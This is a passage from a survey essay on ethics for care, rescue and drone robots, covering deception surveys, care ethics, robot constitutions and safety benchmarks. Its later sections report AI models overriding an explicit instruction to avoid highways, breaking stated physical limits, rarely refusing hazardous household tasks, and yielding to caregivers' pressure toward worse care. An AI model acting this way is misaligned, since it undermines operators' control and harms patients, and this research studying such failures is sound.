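In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), Chen, Surendran and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Penn State asked the public and ethics experts when a robot may deceive someone. They surveyed 100 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and 22 of the 30 experts they invited answered.

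In one scenario, an older adult learning to sort pills gets frustrated and might keep going if given false encouragement. In the other, a child is playing Connect Four, and the robot or an adult could let the child win by playing badly or ignoring cheating. The members of the public gave their own opinions, while the experts said what each of five approaches would imply: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, ethics of care and virtue ethics.

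When the adult and the child had each made one mistake, only the answers based on ethics of care differed significantly between the scenarios, with deception more acceptable for the child (p = 0.031). When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, deceiving the adult was significantly less acceptable than deceiving the child in the public's answers and in those based on four of the five theories, all except social justice theory.

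This makes sense, because someone who wrongly believes they have sorted their pills correctly could poison themselves. But the scenarios differ in the person's age as well as the danger, so the surveys can't separate the effects of the two. Six of the researchers' 12 tests gave significant results, but only three would remain significant after a strict correction for running that many tests. All three are from the case with many mistakes: the public's answers, utilitarianism and ethics of care.

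The experts often weren't sure what a theory implied. They answered "uncertain" to 22% of the questions about pills and 38% of those about the game, and Chen and colleagues left these answers out of the comparison.

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues turned the survey answers about pill-sorting into cases for a Nao robot. The robot uses an ethical framework chosen in advance and finds the case that matches how well the person is doing and whether they are calm or frustrated. It then chooses at random between telling the truth and giving false encouragement, with probabilities taken from the survey. If 30% of the answers favoured deception, it would deceive the person about 30% of the time.

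This is a poor way to handle disagreement about medicine. If 70% of experts think a lie would be wrong, that is a reason for the robot not to tell it. The robot's honesty on most other days does not help the person sorting the pills.

### Few cases and chosen experts

GenEth derived its principle for assisted driving from only six cases. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle doesn't cover everything such a car might face, but they think more cases would refine it. Learning from a few examples is also an advantage, because ethicists agree on few cases and each part of a principle can be traced to the cases behind it. A relative who objects to a robot's decision could ask to see those cases.

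The danger is that GenEth leaves a principle too permissive wherever no case has constrained it. The medication principle prefers notifying even if it is 1 worse for harm, 3 worse for benefit and 1 worse for autonomy. When the same two actions are compared in the opposite order, the principle also prefers not notifying. Adding one more case should fix this, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

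Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on ethicists' intuitions at all. Experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that professional ethicists do much better. Their evidence is indirect, since the review they cite compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They would rather derive a robot's rules by requiring that reasons be consistent. On their account, you may act on a reason only if you can rationally believe that it would still make sense if everyone who had it acted the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test, because nobody would believe the lies if everyone did it.

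Hooker and Kim also object to treating autonomy as a number. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 people by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each person's benefit counts as 1, the wrong to the manager would have to score −10,001 to rule out the testimony, whereas −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would benefit from violating it.

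This is a good objection to adding up scores, but GenEth doesn't have to add them. An ethicist could enter the manager's case with the verdict that the testimony is wrong, and the program could learn a limit on violations of autonomy that applies whatever the benefit. Each threshold concerns one duty, so GenEth also needs no exchange rate between harm and autonomy, unlike Baldi and colleagues' system, which compares a risk of 7 directly with a reluctance of 9. The difficult judgement in GenEth is what counts as one degree of harm. In the case of the woman who refuses her tablets, that judgement could decide whether the nurse hears about her refusal.

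### When ethicists disagree

Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They think it would be unwise to let such machines operate in any area of work where ethicists can't reach a consensus. GenEth can show whether the ethicists differ over which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much weight each deserves.

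Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is itself a choice. In the case of the refused tablets, if ethicists disagree about whether the robot should tell the nurse, the robot can't avoid the decision by asking her, because asking would reveal the refusal. The failing drone can't wait for ethicists to agree either.

The Andersons' restriction works better as a test applied before anyone uses a machine. The nurse robot passes because its case is uncontroversial. In the two-person rescue, the robot may go to either person if both have the same scores.

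But suppose one of them is a child, and ethicists disagree about whether children should come first. Applied strictly, the restriction would keep the robot out of the building, and both people would fall. Designers could leave age out of the scores, but they would be siding with the ethicists who think age shouldn't count.

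## Starting from care and character

The methods described so far focus on the moment when a machine has to choose. The fifth view starts earlier, with the relationships the machine becomes part of. Its supporters think wellbeing lies in these relationships and in the everyday practice of looking after someone, as well as in results. A woman who gets her tablets from a robot may be as healthy as one who gets them from a nurse. But she has missed a conversation, and the nurse has missed a chance to notice that her hands are shaking. On this view, a designer should first ask how a robot will affect good care.

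The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe, who co-wrote the case against moral machines, has built a method around this question called care-centred value-sensitive design. Value-sensitive design means building human values into a technology from the start. Critics complained that it didn't tell designers which values to choose. *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (van Wynsberghe, 2016) takes those values from care ethics. The designer begins with the roles, relationships and responsibilities of the people involved, then weighs consequences and duties to decide what is right.

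### Four phases of care

The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases, each with its own value. In "caring about", someone notices a need, which takes attentiveness. In "caring for", someone accepts responsibility for meeting it. "Care giving" is the work itself and requires competence. In "care receiving", the person shows whether the care has met the need, and the carer responds. Van Wynsberghe calls the value of this last phase reciprocity. A nurse who brings the right tablets at the right time has given care competently, but the care still fails if the patient says that they make her feel sick and nobody listens.

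Reciprocity matters because needs differ between people and change over time. Tronto thinks an institution that assumes needs are fixed will probably harm people when it tries to meet their needs.

Van Wynsberghe therefore limits the method to activities that respond to a need and in which both sides take part intentionally. Oddly, robotic milking qualifies, because the cow walks up to the robot for relief, but looking after someone in a coma does not. Van Wynsberghe stresses that people in comas still need and deserve care. The exclusion is still serious, because it may also apply to some people with advanced dementia, who can do little to protect themselves from a badly designed robot.

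To use the method, a researcher visits the place where the robot will work and describes the existing practice, including its faults, who does what, and how each of the four values appears. The researcher then describes the robot and how the same practice would work with the robot in it. Comparing the two descriptions of the practice shows what the robot would add or take away, and leads to recommendations about its design or use.

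### Lifting a patient

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) point out in *When Should We Use Care Robots?* that lifting someone from bed to wheelchair can involve more than transport. The nurse also makes eye contact, checks the patient's physical and neurological condition, and earns the trust that later helps the patient to be honest about symptoms.

Suppose a nursing home is choosing between a robot like RIBA, which lifts people in its arms, and a powered suit that a nurse wears to make lifting easier. Tronto's phases show how the two differ.

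| Phase and value | Robot that lifts alone | Powered suit worn by a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about (attentiveness) | Detects only what its designers planned for | The nurse may notice pain or confusion |
| Caring for (responsibility) | The home must decide who answers for the lift | The nurse remains responsible |
| Care giving (competence) | Lifts steadily, but staff get less practice | The nurse keeps the skill, with less strain |
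| Care receiving (reciprocity) | Responds to the words and signals it recognises | The nurse can slow down when the patient winces |

The suit does better here, but it needs a nurse for every lift. In a home with too few nurses, the patient might wait an hour to get to the toilet, which is not attentive care. The designers of the first robot could also reduce the difference between the two machines by making the robot wait until a nurse is beside the bed.

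Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would generally let older people decide whether a person or a robot lifts them, because either preference can be legitimate. For some patients, a lift is just a way of getting to the wheelchair, and they may prefer a machine to a sympathetic helper. Others value the contact and may reasonably refuse the robot even if it is safer. A nursing home can't grant every preference, though, and Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe warn that once a home has bought the robots, financial pressure may leave residents with no human alternative.

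Other tasks are easier to divide. Nurses risk exposure to toxins that pass through the skin when they collect urine from children having chemotherapy. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a robot that would collect the sample from the toilet while the nurse waited nearby. The robot could not start until the nurse confirmed being there, and the nurse would then decide whether it should take the sample to the laboratory or test it. The robot would do the dangerous part of the job, while the nurse would stay in touch with the child and remain responsible for the result.

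Caregivers seem to welcome help with heavy work. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of robot, which would deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or help people move about. Respondents in all three countries were generally positive, especially about logistics and physically demanding work, and less so about tasks that need close personal interaction. They expected lighter workloads, lower risks and more autonomy for patients, but worried about unreliable robots, too little human oversight and lost jobs. Caregivers in the three countries shared many of these concerns but ranked and interpreted them differently.

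This partly supports the care-centred view, since the respondents distinguished heavy work from personal contact. But helping someone into bed involves both. The respondents were also caregivers, whose own backs hurt from the lifting, and they answered based on descriptions of robots. A patient might have answered differently.

There is less evidence that the design method itself works. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reported that no known empirical study had followed it. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, adapted it for engineers, who reported that the tools helped them organise what they already knew. When 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compared designs, they judged identical robot behaviour differently in different care settings. This fits Tronto's warning about fixed needs and is a problem for manufacturers that hope to sell the same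 robot to every nursing home.

Hospitals may also have to keep redesigning a robot after it arrives. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* (Nettleton, Brown and colleagues, 2024) follows the trial of a remotely operated robot on a Finnish neurology ward. People's early expectations changed as the trial went on, and roboticists, nurses, patients and managers adapted the robot together.

### What people are able to do and be

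The capability approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum helped to develop, evaluates a life by what a person is able to do and be. Nussbaum's list of basic capabilities includes health, bodily integrity, emotional development and control over one's surroundings. A designer who used this approach for Robbie would ask whether the robot enables Brian Marquis to exercise, eat and wash when he otherwise couldn't, rather than how many reminders it gives. A robot that takes spoken orders can expand one person's capabilities but do nothing for someone who can't speak.

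*Carebots and caregivers* (Vallor, 2011) applies the capabilities approach, care ethics and virtue ethics to the people who give care. Looking after someone can teach patience and empathy, and a robot that takes over the work may take away the chance to learn them. Vallor thinks robots might also help caregivers keep going. Both could be true of Brenda Marquis. Robbie lets her go out, which means less time with Brian but perhaps more energy when she gets home.

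In 2014, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper proposed a more specific list of six values for robots that live with older people: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. Autonomy here means setting your own goals and choosing how to pursue them, while independence means carrying out those choices without needing other people. A man who can't carry his own shopping has lost some independence, but he can still decide what to buy.

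When the six values conflict, Sorell and Draper give priority to autonomy. If the man wants to spend the evening alone, his robot shouldn't keep pressing him to ring his daughter, even though a call would make him better connected. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe acknowledge that care ethicists have traditionally given individual choice less weight, so Sorell and Draper's list is a useful corrective. But the list is designed for people who can make their own decisions, and putting autonomy first gives much less guidance when a robot can't tell whether someone can.

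### Dignity and deception

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that almost every task in caring for older people has a social and emotional side that robots cannot provide. They thought it unethical to replace real company with an imitation. They also argued that even if robots did only chores, care homes short of money would probably use them to cut staff, and residents would see fewer people.

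Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey raised related worries in 2012. People who are lifted and moved around by machines may feel like objects. Someone who talks to a robot as if it cared about them may be deceived, and giving an adult a toy-like companion may amount to treating them as a child. The danger of deception is greatest for people with dementia, who may be unable to keep in mind that the robot is a machine.

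Some of these objections have good replies. In later work that Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe discuss, Amanda Sharkey accepted that robots can also protect dignity, because they don't become rude from tiredness or overwork. A person may also enjoy a robot's conversation without believing that it has feelings, much as people enjoy films. In Eindhoven University of Technology's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home*, the ethicist Lambèr Royakkers suggests that a robot could sometimes ask its user for help, so that the person gives care as well as receiving it. This might make the person feel less like an object, but if the robot only pretended to need help, that would be another deception.

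The most common reply is that the alternative to a robot is often nobody. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) quotes one author who argues that in a pandemic, sociable robots provide company "where it is lacking". This answers the Sparrows' objection to imitation better than their economic argument. A robot may relieve loneliness but later give managers a reason not to hire anyone. Whether that happens depends on budgets and staffing rules, which designers don't control. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* similarly criticizes van Wynsberghe's method for concentrating on design, which can't correct the working conditions of paid carers.

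Leineweber and colleagues' review shows that the same feature of a robot can often help or harm. They screened 1,518 publications, analysed 248, and found at least 60 broad ethical issues affecting care recipients, care providers and society. A robot can reduce someone's dependence on other people but increase their dependence on technology. It can treat people of every race and age alike, though a childish design can stigmatise them. It may intrude less on privacy than a human carer while collecting and transmitting health data. Deception was one of the few issues discussed mainly as a danger.

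The review is a good checklist for a care home, but it doesn't rank the issues or assess the quality of the publications. Its search ended in March 2023, before most of the work on robots that use general-purpose AI models. Because those models let a robot respond in detail to what someone tells it, they make the Sparrows' claim about social needs less certain and the worry about deception stronger.

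### Drones and the people below them

Drones can change how people receive care, even though few people have a relationship with one. Van Wynsberghe, writing as Robbins-van Wynsberghe, and the engineer Dylan Cawthorne developed an ethical framework for drones in public healthcare. It draws four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. A fifth principle, explicability, requires that people can understand how the drone works and find out who is responsible for it.

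Designers translate each principle into values, then into norms for a particular place, and finally into technical requirements. For example, avoiding harm includes protecting privacy, so in a town where people object to cameras overhead, designers could give a drone sonar for landing instead of a camera.

Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe used the framework to design a drone to carry blood samples in Denmark. They kept its weight under 1.5 kg to make it safer. They gave it fixed wings partly because such aircraft always fly forward, so people can see that it isn't hovering to watch them. Its shape, colours and markings resembled an ambulance's, and they proposed an app to tell people when it was nearby.

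They also suggest asking people on the ground for consent. Operators would explain the flights beforehand and stop if, say, 10% of the population strongly disapproved. This threshold keeps one objector from blocking a service that many patients need, but some people will live under flights they never agreed to.

The framework applies to drones that carry supplies between institutions. Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe think that delivering medicine straight to a patient may need the care-centred method instead, because the patient then receives it from a drone rather than a caregiver. Zipline makes such deliveries in Ohio. They may simply be convenient for a busy parent, but someone who lives alone could lose one of the week's few conversations. Even drones that never deliver to patients could reduce patients' contact with caregivers if governments used them to justify spending less on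 local clinics.

Van Wynsberghe and Comes (2019), in *Drones in humanitarian contexts, robot ethics, and the human–robot interaction*, consider a harder case, in which an aid organisation uses a drone to inspect a detention centre for migrants. The drone could count rooms and people, and would keep staff out of danger. But aid workers who visit in person also interview detainees in private, hear reports of torture and do small kindnesses. One detainee said that a few drops of perfume from an aid worker restored a feeling of dignity. Workers who stop visiting may also lose the skill of judging what people need. Van Wynsberghe and Comes would accept a drone that surveyed the grounds while a worker talked to people inside.

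They are also concerned about people who see a drone and don't know whose it is. A family that has fled persecution can't tell from the ground whether an aircraft belongs to an aid agency or to the government they escaped, or whether it is mapping the camp or tracking them. A drone can therefore frighten people without ever touching them. An app is little use to people without phones, and painting the drone in ambulance colours would reassure people only if they recognised the colours and believed nobody hostile would copy them.

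Nobody knows how large this effect is. Van Wynsberghe and Comes cite a study in which heart monitors showed that drones stressed black bears even when the bears didn't run away. This supports their recommendation to study people's reactions, but it doesn't show how people react. They add that refugees shouldn't become test subjects for technology that mainly benefits richer countries. The objection about lost contact is weaker when a drone brings vaccines to a place that aid workers can't reach.

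### Giving a robot a character

Care ethics and virtue ethics are both about what kind of person a good carer is. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) tried to give a robot something like a character, which a care home could adjust to suit its residents. They drew on the ideas from virtue ethics that people learn to act well by observing good examples and that a settled character makes them act consistently.

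A simulated robot reminds a resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the dose. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose for a care worker to read later, or alert the care worker immediately. Its two rules are to obey the resident and to report anyone who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.

The robot may bend a rule if the action it is considering passes two tests. The first is whether an experienced carer would approve. To estimate this, the robot looks up the most similar cases in a collection judged by an elder-care practitioner with over ten years' experience. Each judgement also records whether the practitioner was mainly concerned with autonomy or wellbeing.

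The second test is whether the action fits the robot's character, which consists of settings for how much it values autonomy, how much it values wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. If *C* is the setting for the value that concerned the practitioner, the action must score at least (10 − *C*)/10 on that value. Recording a missed dose scores 0.5 for autonomy, so a robot will break the reporting rule for the sake of autonomy only if its autonomy setting is at least 5. The action must also not score too low on the other value or exceed the robot's risk limit.

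Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters in six cases, which varied the medicine (a painkiller, a blood pressure drug or insulin) and whether the resident had previously missed no doses or two. In the three most serious cases, the two with insulin and the one with the blood pressure drug and two missed doses, every robot alerted the care worker as soon as the resident failed to take the acknowledged dose. The characters differed most over the painkiller.

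| Robot's character | No earlier doses missed | Two earlier doses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding |
| Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Reminds again, then records | Reminds again, then records |
| Moderate on all three settings | Reminds again, then records | Keeps reminding |
| Favours wellbeing, accepts risk | Reminds again, then alerts | Alerts immediately |

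The practitioner would have recorded the missed painkiller in both cases. The cautious robot that favoured autonomy instead kept reminding a resident who plainly didn't want the tablet, because recording carried too much risk for its character. By the system's own scores, a seventh extra reminder violates the resident's autonomy as much as alerting the care worker does.

Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in each case from 1 to 5. Of their 48 ratings, 37 were 4 or 5. The only rating below 3 went to the moderate robot for its repeated reminders about the painkiller. One ethicist gave a 3 to both robots that favoured autonomy for alerting the care worker about the blood pressure drug, arguing that robots with such a strong character should have respected the resident's choice even against the practitioner's advice.

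That comment reveals a weakness in the test. Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, so a robot could score highly for behaving consistently even if its character was wrong for a carer. The simulation also didn't include a real resident, and the robot's examples all came from one practitioner. Ramanayake and Nallur describe it as a deliberately simplified illustration, not meant for real use. They add that three settings can't produce every combination of behaviour a care home might want. For example, no setting would make a robot alert the care worker quickly about a painkiller but only record a missed blood pressure drug.

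The robot is easy to adjust, and it can explain which rule it bent and which past cases it relied on. But it never asks the resident why they aren't taking the medicine, which is where a good carer would start. In the University of Twente's *Designing robots with care*, van Wynsberghe objected that a robot couldn't talk to a patient who refused medicine and persuade them they needed it. A robot that uses a newer AI model could at least ask the patient why they refused.

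### When there are only seconds to decide

Critics can fairly object that care ethics gives little guidance in an emergency, because a machine with two seconds to act can't explore anyone's relationships. Van Wynsberghe accepts that care ethics offers a starting point rather than an equation for solving dilemmas.

Van Wynsberghe replies that the method is for designers, who have much longer than two seconds. They can study a ward for weeks and decide in advance what the robot should do. This works well for the nurse robot. A study of the ward would show that each patient relies on a particular robot, and that someone must take over when that robot is too far away. The designers could then make the nearest robot responsible, and it would leave the thirsty patient and help the one in cardiac arrest.

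The method works less well for the failing drone. Designers using it would talk to people who live under the route, and might move the route away from a school as a result. But they could not use it to decide whether a roof that may be empty is a better place to land than a road with moving cars. For that they need estimates of how likely each landing is to hurt someone, and a way to compare the harms. Van Wynsberghe allows for this by having designers weigh consequences and duties after they have looked at relationships, but care ethics then depends on the other views for the last and hardest step.

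A defender of virtue ethics could answer differently, because a person of good character often acts well without stopping to think. An experienced nurse catches a falling patient before working out why. Ramanayake and Nallur's settings might also let a robot respond quickly and consistently. In the two-person rescue, however, a robot that cares a great deal about wellbeing has equal reason to go to either person, so its character doesn't determine which one it should save.

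## Letting a general-purpose AI model judge from written principles

The consequence engine, the ranked rules and GenEth's duties rely on lists that people wrote in advance. In the sixth view, designers leave much of that work to a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data such as text, images and video. They give the model principles in ordinary language and rely on it to work out what those principles require in the robot's surroundings.

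Rachman and colleagues caption one picture with an order to a robot: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." A robot that only avoided collisions could fill the bath with scalding water. Its designers could add a rule about bath temperature, but they would need others for soup, heating pads and the radiator by the bed. A foundation model has learned from many texts about burns and old age, so its makers hope it will connect the two without a rule for each case.

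### From an instruction to a movement

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual design as a hierarchy. A model that handles language and images plans the task, and separate controllers carry out each step within safety limits.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a similar system from Google DeepMind. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 takes the person's instruction, observes the room and breaks the task into steps. A second model turns each step and the camera images into motor commands. The reasoning model tracks progress until the task is done and corrects the plan if a step fails. When someone asked a humanoid called Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, it walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin.

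For the bath, the plan might be to run the water, check its temperature and call the resident. The reasoning model would make most of the ethical judgements. It could add the temperature check, refuse a step or request help from a person.

Models take time to reason. In *VoLo* (2026), the robot keeps moving while a model monitors it, but the system holds the robot still if the model needs more time to reason mid-task. Holding still works only while the robot has a safe state to stop in, as a robot carrying sheets usually does.

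### What a robot constitution does

A robot constitution is a written list of principles given to an AI model that controls a robot. The idea comes from constitutional AI, a way of steering chatbots with written principles. In the simplest version, developers include the list in the model's instructions, and the model checks each proposed action against it. If an action breaks a principle, the model rejects it and looks for a different action.

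People can write a constitution or have a model generate one from examples. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind generated constitutions from real-world data and amended them with an automatic process, which made blunt rules more nuanced. For instance, a rule against touching people without asking might gain an exception for someone who is falling. The team also compared constitutions of different lengths. A short, general one applies to more situations but leaves more to the model's interpretation.

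To test the constitutions, the team built a benchmark called ASIMOV, with undesirable situations based on real scenes and on hospital reports of injuries. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, which was better than with no constitution. The benchmark consists of situations chosen because something could go wrong, so disagreement in about one case in six is less alarming than it would be in everyday work.

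A constitution is easier to read than the logical rules described earlier. The daughter of a woman who takes heart medicine could read "respect a resident's wishes unless she is in serious danger" and object to the word "serious". But she couldn't tell from the text what the robot would do on a given evening, because that depends on how the model interprets it. In the two-person rescue, if the constitution doesn't say whether a child comes first, the model will still pick one of the two people. Its choice may follow patterns in its training data that nobody selected for this purpose.

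The constitution is only the top layer of protection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. Semantic safety is about what an action means in context, such as whether the person reaching for the hot coffee is a child. The physical layer includes ordinary limits on speed, force and distance. Those limits should work independently of the constitution, so that a robot can't push someone hard even when its model's reasoning supports doing so.

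### Recognising a danger

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. Its written scenarios come from the records of American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could point to him and tell her. The researchers asked models four multiple-choice questions about each scenario and compared the answers with those of five human raters.

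| Question | Accuracy of the top models |
|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? | 92.3% |
| Is the danger highly severe? | 88.7% |
| What effect would the proposed action have on the risk? | 74% |
| How severe would the likeliest injury be after the action? | 66% |

The models were better at naming a danger than at predicting how an action would affect it. A robot needs to do both. If it recognises the risk of poisoning but wrongly judges that telling the grandmother is enough, it could leave the child with the pill in his mouth.

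Jindal and colleagues also tested models on short, realistic AI-generated videos. The top models recognised risks less accurately in the videos than in text, with accuracy falling by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The researchers then asked models to identify the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, which is long enough for a person to fall.

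The third part of the benchmark tested whether models obey written limits. The researchers gave a model rules about its robot body, such as not being able to lift anything over 20 kg, then showed it a picture and asked it to point to objects it could safely handle. The models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These rules were much more definite than "respect a resident's dignity", so a model may fail to follow a constitution even if it can explain what the constitution means.

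Jindal and colleagues used 200 further examples to train a Gemini robotics model to list every object, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and only then answer. This training helped the model break the rules less often than any of the major models, and halved the length of its written reasoning. Similar training might help a model apply a care home's principles, although a model can check the weight of a box more easily than whether a resident minds her daughter knowing about a missed dose.

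### Refusing to do something dangerous

Recognising a hazard is of little use if the robot carries on anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests of whether agents refuse hazardous instructions in simulated homes. SafeAgentBench (2024) has 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. The agents refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE (2025), even some models that were good at perceiving hazards refused almost nothing.

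IS-Bench, also from 2025, covers 388 risks across 161 household scenarios and checks whether an agent takes precautions in the right order. Turning off a hob after wiping it, for example, would be too late. Asking models to reason about safety first made them safer, but they completed fewer of their tasks. In a care home, too much caution can also harm people, for example if a robot leaves someone without a drink.

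All three tests used models that are now at least a year old. Google DeepMind released a newer reasoning model in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume only once the area was clear.

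Its other results are uneven. When the researchers asked how far a task had progressed, in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%, it chose the right band 57.4% of the time. It was 91.3% accurate at finding important moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Stopping a second late hardly matters when running a bath, but could scald someone holding a cup while coffee is poured.

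Google DeepMind also introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognizes when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These abilities are closer to what a care robot would need.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. The company's page on the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 warns that its ability to detect people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. These warnings partly protect the company from liability, but they also fit the test results. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* concluded in July that robots of this kind were still far from ready for the home.

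### Twenty emergency landings

*Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this approach on one of the four cases. In the test, a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, chose emergency landing sites for a drone in a realistic computer simulation of a city.

The system worked in up to 10 rounds. First, conventional software found flat surfaces in the image from the drone's downward camera and cropped out up to five of them. The model ranked these by safety, and an ordinary controller flew the drone to a point above the best one. The model then examined a close-up and either confirmed the site or cancelled. If it confirmed, the drone descended part of the way and checked again, and within five metres of the surface it landed directly.

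The second look was there because a road that is empty when the model chooses it may have a lorry on it when the drone arrives. Simpler software can find a flat surface but may not rank an empty roof above an empty highway as a place to land.

In two prepared scenes, each with a clear roof and a cluttered one, GPT-5 landed the drone safely every time. Ortiz and colleagues then started the drone from 20 points spread across the city, where there was often no obvious choice. The drone landed safely 15 times, always on an open rooftop, and took about 2.2 rounds on average. Of the other five runs, two ended on roofs crowded with air-conditioning equipment, two on highways, and one in a forced landing when the rounds ran out.

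In that last run, the model spent six rounds rejecting parts of a highway because of traffic. It then rejected a roof because of pipes and vents, and found a better roof in the ninth round. As the drone came down, the model mistook some pipes near the touchdown point for two birds and cancelled the landing to protect them.

One of the highway landings resembled the laboratory robot's dithering in the two-person rescue. The model chose the highway in all five rounds, cancelling when vehicles appeared, and landed when the road happened to clear. Its first answer mentioned the risk of oncoming traffic. According to Ortiz and colleagues, it also decided that the lack of traffic outweighed an explicit instruction to avoid highways. This could be reasonable when the alternatives are worse. But an operator who had promised the town that its drones would avoid highways would want to know that the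 model might weigh that promise against other considerations.

Speed was another problem. GPT-5 took 25.8 seconds on average to answer, and each full round required two answers. In the failing drone case, the drone has perhaps twenty seconds of controlled flight left, so it would lose control before the first answer arrived. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in 3.8 seconds. If it also needed 2.2 rounds, it would spend about 17 seconds answering, leaving about three seconds to fly. It was also less reliable, and its success rate in the prepared scenes was sometimes as low as 80%.

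A model small enough to run on the drone would still work if the same emergency cut the connection to a distant data centre. But in one prepared scene, the smallest GPT-5 model picked the clear roof in only 20% of trials. Newer models have narrowed this gap. Hansen and Xu put Gemini Robotics ER 2's response time at under a second, and Google DeepMind has released a separate movement-control model that runs on the robot. Neither development shows how well a 2026 model would choose between a roof and a road.

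### How many mistakes are too many

Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability would make 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a year, it would have to get about 99.99997% of its movements right.

Most mistakes would be harmless, such as a dropped pillowcase. If one in a thousand could injure someone, the robot would make a dangerous mistake every ten days. If a separate safety check caught nine out of ten of these, one would get through every hundred days, but in a care home with ten such robots, one would get through every ten days.

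It is also hard to show by testing that a model is reliable enough. If a robot completes 300 independent trials without a failure, its operators can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To show by the same method that it makes no more than one mistake a year, they would need about 11 million movements without a mistake, which would take one robot three years. Many robots could share the work, but the operators would have to start again with each new version of the model. The trials would also have to resemble the robot's real work. GPT-5 made no mistakes in two prepared scenes, but it did make mistakes in the rest of the simulated city.

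Model checking avoids this problem for a small program with ranked rules, but nobody can model-check a foundation model in a real bathroom. Defenders of foundation models can fairly reply that the small program would often also depend on a neural network to locate people.

People also make mistakes, and an exhausted night nurse may make more than a good model, so the model should be compared with the care someone would otherwise receive. But a fault in a widely used model could affect every robot that runs it at once, while a nurse's mistakes affect one ward.

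### Giving in to the user

Developers train models to be helpful, which can make them too willing to agree. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects advice about someone else's care. They used clinical guidelines to write 450 cases about older adults, children and animals. An AI model played the caregiver, and the model under test played a doctor or vet. The medical facts in each case stayed the same, but in some conversations the caregiver wanted a worse treatment.

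The researchers took cases where the adviser gave appropriate advice in answer to a neutral question, then counted how often it gave inappropriate advice within five exchanges. Some advice became inappropriate even without pressure. When the caregiver stated a preference for worse care, the share of cases with inappropriate advice was 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Under this pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases in its first reply, 42.0% by the second and 70.2% by the fifth. In one case, it offered unneeded acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still stating its objections.

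Caregivers were especially persuasive when they stressed practical difficulties. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 33.9% of the time when the caregiver simply preferred worse care, and 65.2% of the time when the caregiver also stressed that the right care would be hard to manage. The caregiver's manner mattered much less when they stated no preference.

In 112 of the elder-care cases, Mishra and colleagues compared a patient asking for worse care with an adult child asking for it on the patient's behalf. Both requests had about the same effect. This is troubling because a woman may have the right to refuse her own tablets, but her son doesn't have the same right to refuse them for her. The models also often advised the adult child without asking what the patient wanted.

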